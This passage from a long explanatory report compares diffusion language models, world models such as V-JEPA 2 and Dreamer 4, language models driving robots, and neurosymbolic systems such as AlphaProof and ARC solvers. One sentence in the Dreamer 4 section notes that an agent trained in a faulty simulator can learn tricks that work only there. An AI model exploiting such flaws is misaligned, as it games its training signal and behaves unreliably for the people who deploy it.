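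An autoregressive model serving eight users processes eight tokens at a time, less than 3% of that capacity. A diffusion model with blocks of 32 processes 8 × 32 = 256 tokens at a time, which is close to the limit. Wang and colleagues point out that bigger blocks would add little more speed.

Diffusion does much more arithmetic than autoregressive generation, however. If a block of 32 tokens takes eight passes, the chip processes 256 tokens to produce 32. The ratio is worse for models that mask the whole text. Ni and colleagues estimate that one pass of such a model takes about as much arithmetic as an autoregressive model with a KV cache needs for the entire answer. The 64-pass answer in Raschka's example would therefore take roughly 64 times the arithmetic, though in far fewer sequential steps.

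Diffusion models are fast mainly when chips would otherwise have unused capacity. A provider with 300 users on each chip can already keep the chip busy with an autoregressive model, and might well lose money by switching to diffusion. According to Wang and colleagues, the reported throughput of open-weight diffusion models is about 2.5 times that of autoregressive models at similar accuracy, and the reported figure for commercial systems is up to ten times.

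### Mercury 3 and the small-model tier

Inception released its largest model, Mercury 3, on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, four to eight times the speed of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, and beats both across a range of benchmarks. Both are small, fast models, well below GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. All the measurements are Inception's own. A day after the launch, Constantin (2026) noted in *Inception's Mercury 3* that no outside group had published a test.

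Independent figures are available for its predecessor, Mercury 2.5, which came out in September. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* gave its speed as 1,107 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5 Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* measured 770, about 30% less. That was still the second-fastest result among 175 comparable models, which had a typical speed of 109. Mercury 2.5 scored 12 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, just below the median of 13 for its class, while the strongest models score above 50.

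For some uses, the speed is worth having even at that level of ability. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a job would spend about 15 minutes writing at 109 tokens per second and just over 2 minutes at 770. Inception quotes a customer, TinyFish, whose web-browsing agent completed half of 50 live navigation tasks with Mercury 3, more than with GPT-6.1 Sol. That is encouraging, but with only 50 tasks, luck could easily shift the score by seven percentage points either way.

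Mercury 3's price advantage depends on a launch discount. Inception halved the standard price of $0.20 per million input tokens and $0.70 per million output tokens. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) reports that, at the launch price, input costs the same as for Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna and output costs 35% less. At the standard price, then, input would cost twice as much as theirs and output about 30% more. Ermon told Hiner that Inception may be able to make the launch price permanent.

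Inception also presents Mercury 3 as proof that diffusion scales. The model has more than 40 times as many parameters as Mercury 1, released in February 2025, and scores three times as high on standard benchmarks. But the company also changed how it trains its models over those 20 months, and used agents running Mercury 3 to speed up the model. The comparison shows that diffusion models can get much better, but not whether they improve faster or slower than autoregressive models for the same extra compute. Hiner suggests that they could match the leading models within a year, which looks optimistic given Mercury 2.5's score.

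Autoregressive models can also be very fast on suitable hardware. In February 2026, Willison (2026) reported that OpenAI was serving GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark at more than 1,200 tokens per second, and that the start-up Taalas had reached 17,000 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, by building a chip for that model alone. Mercury is notable for reaching such speeds on general-purpose chips.

### Training repeatedly on the same text

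If fresh text runs short, developers can train a model on the same text for many epochs, or complete passes. Autoregressive models gain almost as much from the first few repetitions as from fresh text, but then they start to overfit, which means they memorise the training text and their loss on held-out text rises.

Prabhudesai and colleagues tested whether diffusion models handle repeated data better than autoregressive models. They trained 100 models of each kind, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens of web text for up to 800 epochs. Both kinds used the same transformer design and training settings.

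When trained on 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. The diffusion models were far behind early in training but showed no overfitting within the compute available. The researchers estimated that repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for about 4 epochs of autoregressive training and about 100 epochs of diffusion training.

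To put a value on repetition, the team used an existing formula for the amount of fresh text that E epochs over U unique tokens are worth:

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(E−1)/R))

A larger R means repetition stays useful for longer. The fitted values were about 31 for autoregressive models and about 500 for diffusion. By this formula, training for 100 epochs is equivalent to one pass over about 31 times as much unique text for an autoregressive model, and about 91 times as much for a diffusion model. The autoregressive figure is less reliable, because the formula assumes repetition never hurts performance and so can't represent overfitting.

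The fitted curves also give the compute at which diffusion catches up, which grows with the amount of unique text:

C ≈ 192 × U^2.174 FLOP

For 100 million tokens of training text, diffusion gains an advantage at about 4.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Doubling the text multiplies that threshold by about 4.5, so a developer with plenty of text would need an enormous amount of compute to benefit from diffusion. The fit covers only 25 to 100 million tokens, and extrapolating it to the trillions used to train leading models is risky.

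The lower loss mostly carried over to benchmark scores. In a larger test on 500 million unique tokens, the diffusion model did better on seven of nine benchmarks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, it scored 79.1% and the autoregressive model scored 67.8%. The autoregressive model was ahead by about two points on COPA, a test of cause and effect.

Ni and colleagues trained diffusion and autoregressive models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs. The diffusion models overtook autoregressive models of the same size on benchmarks, and did so earlier at larger sizes. Adding parameters made the autoregressive models overfit sooner but helped the diffusion models throughout. Even the smallest diffusion model beat every autoregressive model. The same pattern held for mixture-of-experts models.

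In another set of runs, the team kept the model at 1 billion parameters and the training total at 96 billion tokens, but varied how many of those tokens were unique. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an autoregressive one with 1.5 billion, and the researchers concluded that diffusion gets at least three times as much out of each token. With more than about 1.5 billion unique tokens, diffusion didn't catch up before the runs ended. Diffusion also took longer to overtake autoregression when the text was of higher quality.

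These crossovers came sooner than the formula predicts. For a billion unique tokens, it puts the crossover at about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, twelve times the compute used in a full run of the 1-billion-parameter model. But Ni and colleagues compared models of equal size on benchmarks, while the formula concerns the lowest loss each method can reach with a given amount of compute.

The most practical test was in programming, where good text really is limited. Ni and colleagues trained two models, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion unique tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model moved ahead early in training on one pair of coding benchmarks but only near the end on another.

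Ni and colleagues trained diffusion models for up to 1,000 epochs and found that they do eventually overfit. They estimate that a diffusion model needs more than 100 times as much training compute as an autoregressive model to reach its best performance, which is usually much higher than the autoregressive model's best. The extra compute might be worthwhile for someone with a small, valuable dataset, such as medical records or robot logs.

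### Whether better training closes the gap

Autoregressive models might match diffusion models if they trained on more varied versions of each text. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that hiding some of the input tokens or randomly dropping attention weights didn't help, but training an autoregressive model on 16 different orderings of each text brought its loss close to that of diffusion. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the input did improve their autoregressive models, but diffusion stayed well ahead.

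Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, raise the more damaging objection that both studies used the same mild weight decay for the two kinds of model. Weight decay shrinks the numbers a network learns slightly towards zero at every training step, which makes memorising harder. Earlier work had found that autoregressive models need much more of it when they train on repeated text.

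Xu and colleagues trained diffusion and autoregressive models with 257 million parameters on 100 million unique tokens. With mild weight decay, they reproduced diffusion's advantage, with a loss of 3.60 compared with 3.88 for the autoregressive model. Strong weight decay improved both models but gave the autoregressive model the lower loss, 3.42 compared with 3.48. Because the diffusion figure is an upper limit, the true losses may be about equal. Results were similar at 140 and 664 million parameters.

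Most of the reported advantage therefore seems to come from comparing diffusion with badly regularised autoregressive models. The reply's experiments leave open whether this holds at the scale of Ni and colleagues' runs, which used ten times as much unique text and models up to 12 times as large. They may also slightly understate diffusion's performance, because the team tuned the weight decay for autoregressive training and reused it for diffusion.

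Masking still helps when a model is trained with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues gave autoregressive models a second training task, predicting the next token from a partly masked copy of the text. This lowered the loss at every size, by 0.006 at 72 million parameters and 0.03 at 1.4 billion. They estimate that it helps as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The finished model still writes from left to right, so developers can get this benefit without adopting diffusion.

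### The compute penalty when text is plentiful

Diffusion models are clearly behind autoregressive models on fresh text. A widely cited scaling study by Nie and colleagues found that a masked diffusion model needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to reach the same loss. Kuleshov and colleagues think this figure is out of date. Wang and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to revise it, with compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP.

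Part of the gap came from the scoring method. The usual upper bound on the loss is equivalent to filling in blanks in a random order, which no deployed model does. The new score follows the order the model would use, starting with the blank it predicts most confidently, and sums the exact loss on each true token. This change alone cut the multiple from 17.8 to 12.8 for the same trained models. Block diffusion and the encoder-decoder design accounted for the rest of the improvement.

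| Diffusion model | Tokens per block | Training compute relative to an autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text masked, old scoring | – | 17.8 |
| Whole text masked, exact scoring | – | 12.8 |
| Blocks, single network | 32 | 9.6 |
| Blocks, encoder-decoder | 32 | 7.8 |
| Blocks, encoder-decoder | 16 | 6.3 |
| Blocks, encoder-decoder | 8 | 4.6 |
| Blocks, encoder-decoder | 4 | 3.0 |

Even the best of these has a compute-equivalent gain of only about 0.33. The multiples also favor diffusion, because the exact score is calculated as if the model filled in one blank at a time. That leaves out any quality lost by filling in several at once, which is how diffusion gets its speed.

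The gap may shrink as training runs get larger, since the fitted loss curves fall slightly faster for diffusion. But the gap between encoder-decoder diffusion and the autoregressive model remained in a check at 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A model that is expensive to train can still be worthwhile if it is cheap to run. Sander Dieleman, who used to work on diffusion language models, suggests in *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) that researchers may have been slow to take this into account. He recalls that in 2023 a method almost 100 times less efficient to train was hard to take seriously, and that the field had only just begun to consider the cost of running models. If a diffusion model with blocks of 16 cost 6.3 times as much to train as an autoregressive model but 40% as much to run, it would cost less overall once the autoregressive model's lifetime running costs passed about nine times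 its training cost. A popular model's running costs might plausibly reach that level.

Developers can also avoid much of the training cost by converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model, as they did with Dream. But someone still has to train the autoregressive model first, and diffusion then becomes more a way of speeding up transformers than a competitor to them.

Small blocks reduce the training penalty most, but they may weaken the case for diffusion when text is scarce. If the benefit comes from training on many orderings, as Prabhudesai and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests, a model with blocks of four tokens gets much less of it. Each block has only 16 masked versions, and the model never learns to predict an early block from a later one. Prabhudesai and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had measured how these intermediate designs trade compute against data,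 and Wang and colleagues tested only plentiful text.

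## The case for agents built on world models

Recurrent and diffusion models change how a network reads or writes text, but researchers who favor world models object to relying so heavily on text. They argue that text leaves out most of what an agent needs to know to act in the physical world, and that an agent should learn to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions.

The best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, makes a similar case and founded World Labs in San Francisco.

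### What text leaves out

A recipe tells the cook to crack an egg but not how hard to squeeze it, because people rarely write down what readers already know from using their hands. *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the roboticist Martial Hebert on the same problem. Picking up a coffee mug involves the mug's shape, the movement of the hand and the contact between them, which Hebert considers much more complex than predicting the next word. According to Li, language models learn the statistics of text, whereas world models learn the statistics of space and time, including how objects respond to force.

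Text also records what happened far more often than what would have happened otherwise. An agent choosing between pushing and lifting a box needs to predict both outcomes, though it will see only one. LeCun therefore defines a world model as something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions".

The argument was stronger when language models trained only on text. The leading ones now also train on images, which show things like mugs and hands. Researchers still disagree about whether predicting the next word or pixel is a good way to learn from this material, and whether an agent needs a separate predictor.

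### Predicting representations instead of pixels

LeCun's preferred design is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the missing part of a scene rather than its exact pixels. When a ball rolls across a lawn, its path is predictable but the position of each blade of grass is not. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity trying to predict the grass.

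In training, a program hides patches of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part into vectors, known as its representation. A second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the vectors that the encoder would have produced for the hidden patches. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, write the error as

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the masked video, y is the complete one, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The bars mean that the program adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of numbers.

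The error in this objective would be zero if the encoder gave the same vector for every video, but the representation would be useless. This failure is called representation collapse. To discourage it, V-JEPA 2 computes the targets with Ē, a second copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of E's. Each training step adjusts E and P to match the targets, but a restriction called stop-gradient prevents it from adjusting Ē to make the targets easier to predict. These measures steer training away from collapse but don't rule it out, because a constant output would still give zero error.

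### Planning with V-JEPA 2

Assran, LeCun and their colleagues at Meta trained an encoder with a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video. Ordinary video doesn't record the motor commands that cause the movements it shows, so the team froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. These recordings included the arm's movements but no labels for the task or whether the arm had succeeded.

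The user gives the model a picture of the goal, such as a cup held in the gripper. The encoder turns the goal and the current camera image into vectors, and the program uses the predictor to test possible movements. Suppose the goal's vector is (4, 2). If the predictor gives (1, 2) for a move to the left and (3, 2) for a move to the right, the distances from the goal are 3 and 1, so the arm moves right. The real program samples 800 movements, keeps the best, samples new ones close to them and repeats this ten times. After the arm makes one movement, the camera takes a new picture and the program plans again.

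The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded movements. Octo had trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the whole dataset that V-JEPA 2's 62 hours came from. Each result below covers 20 attempts.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a target | 100% | 100% |
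| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move a cup while holding it | 15% | 75% |
| Move a box while holding it | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

A comparison of V-JEPA 2 with Nvidia's Cosmos, which generates video, supports LeCun's objection to predicting pixels. Planning a single movement with Cosmos took four minutes on one graphics chip. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates. In ten attempts with each object, V-JEPA 2 picked up and placed the cup eight times and the box five times, while Cosmos failed every time.

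These were simple tasks, though, and the researchers helped the system. For pick-and-place, they supplied images of two intermediate goals as well as the final one, and the program switched between them on a fixed schedule. In the Cosmos comparison, both systems planned only one movement ahead. Planning further is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially. The team also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

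LeCun's later projects address some of these weaknesses. French Tech Journal's pages on AMI Labs describe LeWorldModel (2026), which LeCun developed with Lucas Maes and others at Meta and the Canadian institute Mila. It has only about 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from raw pixels. Its training objective has two terms, one for the prediction error and one that keeps the representations spread out to prevent collapse. It plans 48 times faster than systems built on large pre-trained models. That speed is useful for a robot, but a model this small provides little evidence about whether JEPA improves with scale.

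Another project, HWM, uses two world models that share an encoder and work on different timescales. The slower one can plan in large steps and set intermediate goals for the faster one. These goals could replace the pictures that people had to supply to V-JEPA 2.

### Generating the scene itself

Another family of world models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and the Minecraft simulator Oasis, generates the next picture instead of an abstract summary. These simulators usually compress recent frames into vectors, add the user's latest action and produce the next frame by diffusion. That frame then becomes part of the input for the next one. Other developers generate a three-dimensional scene, whose stored geometry stays the same when the camera turns away, whereas a frame-by-frame simulator may not retain what was there.

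A world model that generates good images may still get the physics wrong. In a test by the developers of a rival simulator, a person played inside several models of Minecraft and attempted 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed five in the large version of Oasis. In the building tasks, it generated large structures after the player had placed only a few blocks.

Li calls models of this kind "renderers" when they aim mainly at realistic images, and according to O'Brien, she thinks they can't teach robots much. Some Chinese developers agree. At a July 2026 forum covered by the business site 虎嗅网 in *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026), the AI researcher Tao Dacheng complained that most computing power goes into making simulated worlds look right, and too little into making actions succeed.

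Robot makers are combining the two goals in "world action models", which predict how a scene will change and derive the robot's movements from that prediction. The Chinese company Robotera says its model, VPP2, completed 58.5% of tasks on real two-armed robots without extra training for the test, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (2026).

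### Practising inside a simulator

V-JEPA 2 searches for a good action while the robot waits. The Dreamer agents from Google DeepMind do most of that computation in advance by practising inside a learned simulator. Practising in simulation suits robots because a half-trained robot can break things.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe the fourth version, Dreamer 4, and test it in Minecraft. They trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' mouse and keyboard actions. Training had three phases:

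1. A transformer learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. It cleans up each frame in four passes instead of the 64 or more that diffusion models typically need.
2. The same network learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards, which here meant recognising when a task such as chopping wood was complete.
3. The agent practised. Starting from a recorded moment, it chose an action, the simulator predicted the result, and the agent chose again. Training made actions more likely if they led to better results than expected and less likely if they led to worse ones. It also discouraged the agent from drifting too far from human play.

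In the third phase, a reward t steps away counts for 0.997ᵗ of its value. At 20 steps per second, a reward counts for 55% of its value if it is ten seconds away and 3% if it is a minute away. Finding a diamond takes an experienced person about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The researchers therefore had to guide the agent through a fixed sequence of smaller tasks.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in only 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long games, but no earlier agent had obtained any without practising in the real game. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier step, in 29% of games. For comparison, the team fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small Google language model that can process images, to play from the same recordings. Gemma 3 made the pickaxe in 11% of games, even though its original training had used far more data and compute.

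Practice doesn't explain all of this difference, because a version of Dreamer 4 that skipped the third phase and only imitated people also did better than the Gemma agent. Learning to predict Minecraft video therefore seems to have taught the network more that was useful for playing than general training on text and images taught Gemma. However, the test favours Dreamer, which had learned to predict the same game it then played.

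For robotics, the small amount of action data needed may matter more than the diamonds. When the researchers kept all the video but supplied actions for only 100 hours of it, the simulator responded to actions almost as accurately as with the full set. On two measures of picture similarity, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement gained from all 2,541 hours of actions. A robot might likewise learn mostly from web video, with only a few recordings of its own movements.

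A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft. But the model uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video as context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves. Such errors matter more when training an agent than when a person is playing, because the agent can learn tricks that work only in the faulty simulator.

### Language models that control robots

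In July 2025, *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* described language models as lacking an embodied understanding of the physical world. By September 2026, that judgement looked dated. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics there, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge. The results were very good after five attempts, according to Williams (2026) in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

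Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test that followed in November. The firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, the model had five practice episodes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The firm then tested it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

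GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra made no mistakes in playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor. All the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine.

Results on real robots are also improving quickly. In the robotics company XDOF's Ember-0 test, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, averaged 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

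However, these language models don't do the whole job. In Anthropic's robot tests, language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised a controller that had already learned basic movement. The controller handles balance and grip while the language model decides what to do next. Hebert's point about the coffee mug may therefore hold for the controller, even if a language model can direct it.

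Language models are also slow and expensive as robot controllers. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a real-robot benchmark. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115 in model usage. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, attributes the delay to slow reasoning and internet connections, and predicts that developers can overcome it.

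### What the Mercedes-Benz trial supports

In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order required by the line. It succeeded 96% of the time. The result isn't necessarily a success for world models just because the robot works in the physical world.

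But *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes the system as a vision-language-action model. Developers make such models by taking a language model that can process images and training it on robot data to produce movements. These models normally turn a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement, without predicting and comparing the results of several options. A second model, Gemini Robotics-ER, keeps track of the whole job. In an earlier pair, the ER model sent the action model a natural-language instruction for each step (Google DeepMind, 2025).

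The 96% figure therefore supports building robot controllers from language models, but not leaving out robot data. It also isn't evidence against training in learned simulators.

It also covers only one repetitive task. DeepMind has not disclosed how many trials it ran or how fast the robot worked, as 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In DeepMind's tests of the previous version, success rates on tasks that need a dexterous hand ranged from 92% for unscrewing a light bulb to 32% for using a dustpan, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

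### Whether language models already contain world models

A language model might not need a separate world model if it has already learned one. For example, a coding agent's transcript alternates between the agent's commands and the computer's output. A network that learns to predict the whole transcript learns both what an agent would do and how the computer would respond. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares language models with Dreamer 4 and notes that in a language model, the policy (the part that chooses actions) and the world model are the same network.

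The predictions may not be good enough for physical work. According to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a language model in the robot benchmark RoboColiseum correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the testers added a hint to grip the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands. Any language model could have written such a hint, so this one probably had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it to predict what a bad grip would do.

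Video training gave better predictions in at least one direct test. Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on kitchen videos that stopped one second before a person's next action. The correct action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the types of action. The best earlier system, PlausiVL, used a language model and scored 27.6%. Even a version of V-JEPA 2 with 300 million parameters beat PlausiVL, which has 8 billion. PlausiVL dates from 2024, though, and current language models might do much better.

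Better robot control may also depend on training that developers don't describe. Playground compared 21 language models and found that those with higher coding scores usually control robots better, as expected if they work by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robots far better than its coding score predicted, and a general measure of ability didn't explain the difference. Playground suggests that laboratories have started to fine-tune their models for robots. If so, the recent gains show that language models learn physical skills readily, but not that they had already learned those skills from text.

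### The lack of a shared scale

The gap between the two approaches is hard to measure because their developers mostly run different tests. V-JEPA 2's success rates come from tasks with a few objects on a table, and Dreamer 4's come from Minecraft, so neither can be compared to 61 successes with a simulated humanoid.

A high score for generating video doesn't show that a robot could use a world model's predictions. In November 2026, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published four separate rankings for the different approaches, which 智东西 reported in *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026). The world-model ranking compares 16 video generators on 1,113 questions. Another scores 30 models on 13,262 questions about reasoning in physical settings, and the other two cover robot manipulation, in simulation and on real machines.

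Playground's Robot Intelligence Index comes closest to a common scale. It combines many benchmarks into one rating, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of scoring higher on the same test. Language models held the top two places in late November, ahead of every dedicated robot design. The odds of the leading system outscoring π0, the best robot model in the index in October 2024, doubled about every five months until September 2026. They have since doubled about every five weeks, mostly because of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, while dedicated designs have stayed on the slower trend. On this evidence, world models aren't catching up in robot control.

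The order can reverse on individual benchmarks. A week after Playground's report, a world action model from the start-up Manifold AI led the main ranking of RoboDojo-Sim, a simulated benchmark, with a score of 36.05. It ranked above entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and the robotics company Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026). In RoboColiseum, language models did better than specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four language models lost to a specialised model at tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

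A fair test would give both kinds of agent the same robot, the same recordings of its movements and the same time to choose each action. The language models in these rankings can take half an hour to do a task, and nobody outside the laboratories knows how much robot data they were trained on.

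## The case for combining neural networks with symbolic methods

Dreamer 4 stores what it has learned about Minecraft in the weights of a neural network, where nobody can read or correct a single rule. A programmer simulating the same game would write its rules as code. Symbolic methods, such as algebra systems, logic solvers and ordinary computer programs, apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. A neurosymbolic system combines a symbolic method with a neural network.

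Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for about 30 years that neural networks should be combined with symbolic methods. He objects that neural networks learn patterns that hold in their training data but often fail outside it. A network trained to multiply three-digit numbers may get ten-digit ones wrong, whereas the method taught in schools works at any length. People can also inspect that method, prove it correct and reuse it inside a larger program. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that making models bigger is not enough. They recommend combined systems above all for work that requires structured knowledge, explanations and trust.

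François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, cares most about how efficiently a system learns a new skill. He wants AI to write a short new program for each unfamiliar problem, and founded the laboratory Ndea to pursue this.

### Proposing and checking

In the simplest combination, a network proposes answers and a program checks them. If an answer fails, the network can use the error message to repair it. Wolfram Cloud's *AI for Mathematics* describes this loop for proof assistants such as Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs as code. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

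A checker makes repeated guessing worthwhile. Suppose a network solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Without a checker, the user has 500 answers and no reliable way to pick out the good ones. (Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller.)

### Searching for a program

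An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Here is a tiny invented one, in which 0 is blank, 1 is red and 2 is blue:

```
Example 1        Example 2        Test
1 0     0 2      1 1     0 2      1 0     ? ?
0 0  →  0 0      0 0  →  0 2      1 0  →  ? ?
```

Suppose the solver has four operations: mirror the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, rotate it a quarter turn clockwise, and recolour red as blue. That allows four one-step programs and 16 two-step programs. No one-step program fits Example 1, because the red square has to change both place and colour. Four two-step programs fit, since the solver can either mirror or rotate the grid and can recolour it before or after. In Example 2, mirroring would leave the filled row at the top, so only rotation works. Rotating and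 recolouring the test grid gives a blue top row, 2 2 above 0 0.

Trying every program soon becomes impractical. With 100 operations there are 10¹² six-step programs, which would take nearly 12 days to run at a million a second. If a neural network narrows the choice to five likely operations at each step, only 15,625 programs remain, and the search takes a fraction of a second. But the search will fail if the network leaves out an operation the puzzle needs.

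Chollet's proposed system works along these lines, according to The Decoder. Deep learning first extracts reusable pieces of program from large datasets and stores them in a library. For each new problem, a network suggests promising pieces and a symbolic search assembles them. The system then adds any useful new combinations to the library. In the puzzle above, it might save "rotate and recolour" as a single operation, so that a short search could find longer programs.

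Language models made a cruder combination of neural networks and symbolic methods practical, because they can write whole programs in Python. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system by Ryan Greenblatt from June 2024 that generated and refined thousands of candidate programs per puzzle. It scored 43% on the original test, ARC-AGI-1, and cost $40,000. Six months later, Jeremy Berman used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best programs and produces variations on them, and scored 53.6% for $2,900.

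### Building rules into the network

Developers can also make a rule part of the network's calculation. Robin Manhaeve and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with a system called DeepProbLog. In one task, the network receives pictures of two handwritten digits, but the training data gives only their sum.

Suppose the network gives the first picture an 80% chance of being a 0 and a 20% chance of being a 1, and the second picture 30% and 70%. Under the rule of addition, the sum is 1 if the digits are 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, so its probability is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the correct sum is 1, the loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.48. Because this calculation consists of multiplications and additions, gradient descent can trace the error back through it and improve the digit recogniser, even though nobody labelled the individual digits.

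Because the rule for addition is written into the program, the network doesn't have to learn it and can't get it wrong. But someone has to know the rule and write it down, which is hard to do for a conversation or a legal dispute. The calculation can also become very large. A program that considers every possible reading of two four-digit numbers has to consider 100 million of them.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

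Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, introduced in January 2024, relied mostly on a symbolic deduction engine. The engine applied the rules of geometry to a diagram until it reached the desired conclusion or ran out of new facts. If it ran out, a language model added a point or line to the diagram, and the engine ran again. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads.

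AlphaProof followed in July 2024 and covered other parts of mathematics. People first translated each problem into Lean. A network then suggested steps, a tree search explored them, and Lean rejected the invalid ones. The proofs that Lean accepted also served as training data. Together with an updated AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

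In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) took these systems as a sign of what would come after chatbots. He also predicted that generative AI would soon "flame out", but this hasn't happened.

A year later, DeepMind reached gold-medal standard with a model that reasoned in ordinary language from start to finish. Infinite Faculty's *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, an essay from August 2026, argues that removing the strict symbolic structure improved the system's results and made it more general. That may be right, but the underlying models also improved during the year. The start-up Harmonic posted formal Lean proofs for five problems from the same Olympiad, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. DeepMind's model also solved five, so working in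 Lean can't have been much of a handicap.

### The ARC results

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, which launched in March 2026, puts an agent in small games without explaining the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need.

Small recursive models tackle the grid puzzles without writing programs. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has only 7 million parameters. It starts with a draft answer and some working notes, stored as vectors, then runs the same network many times to revise both. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with recurrent models such as Mamba.

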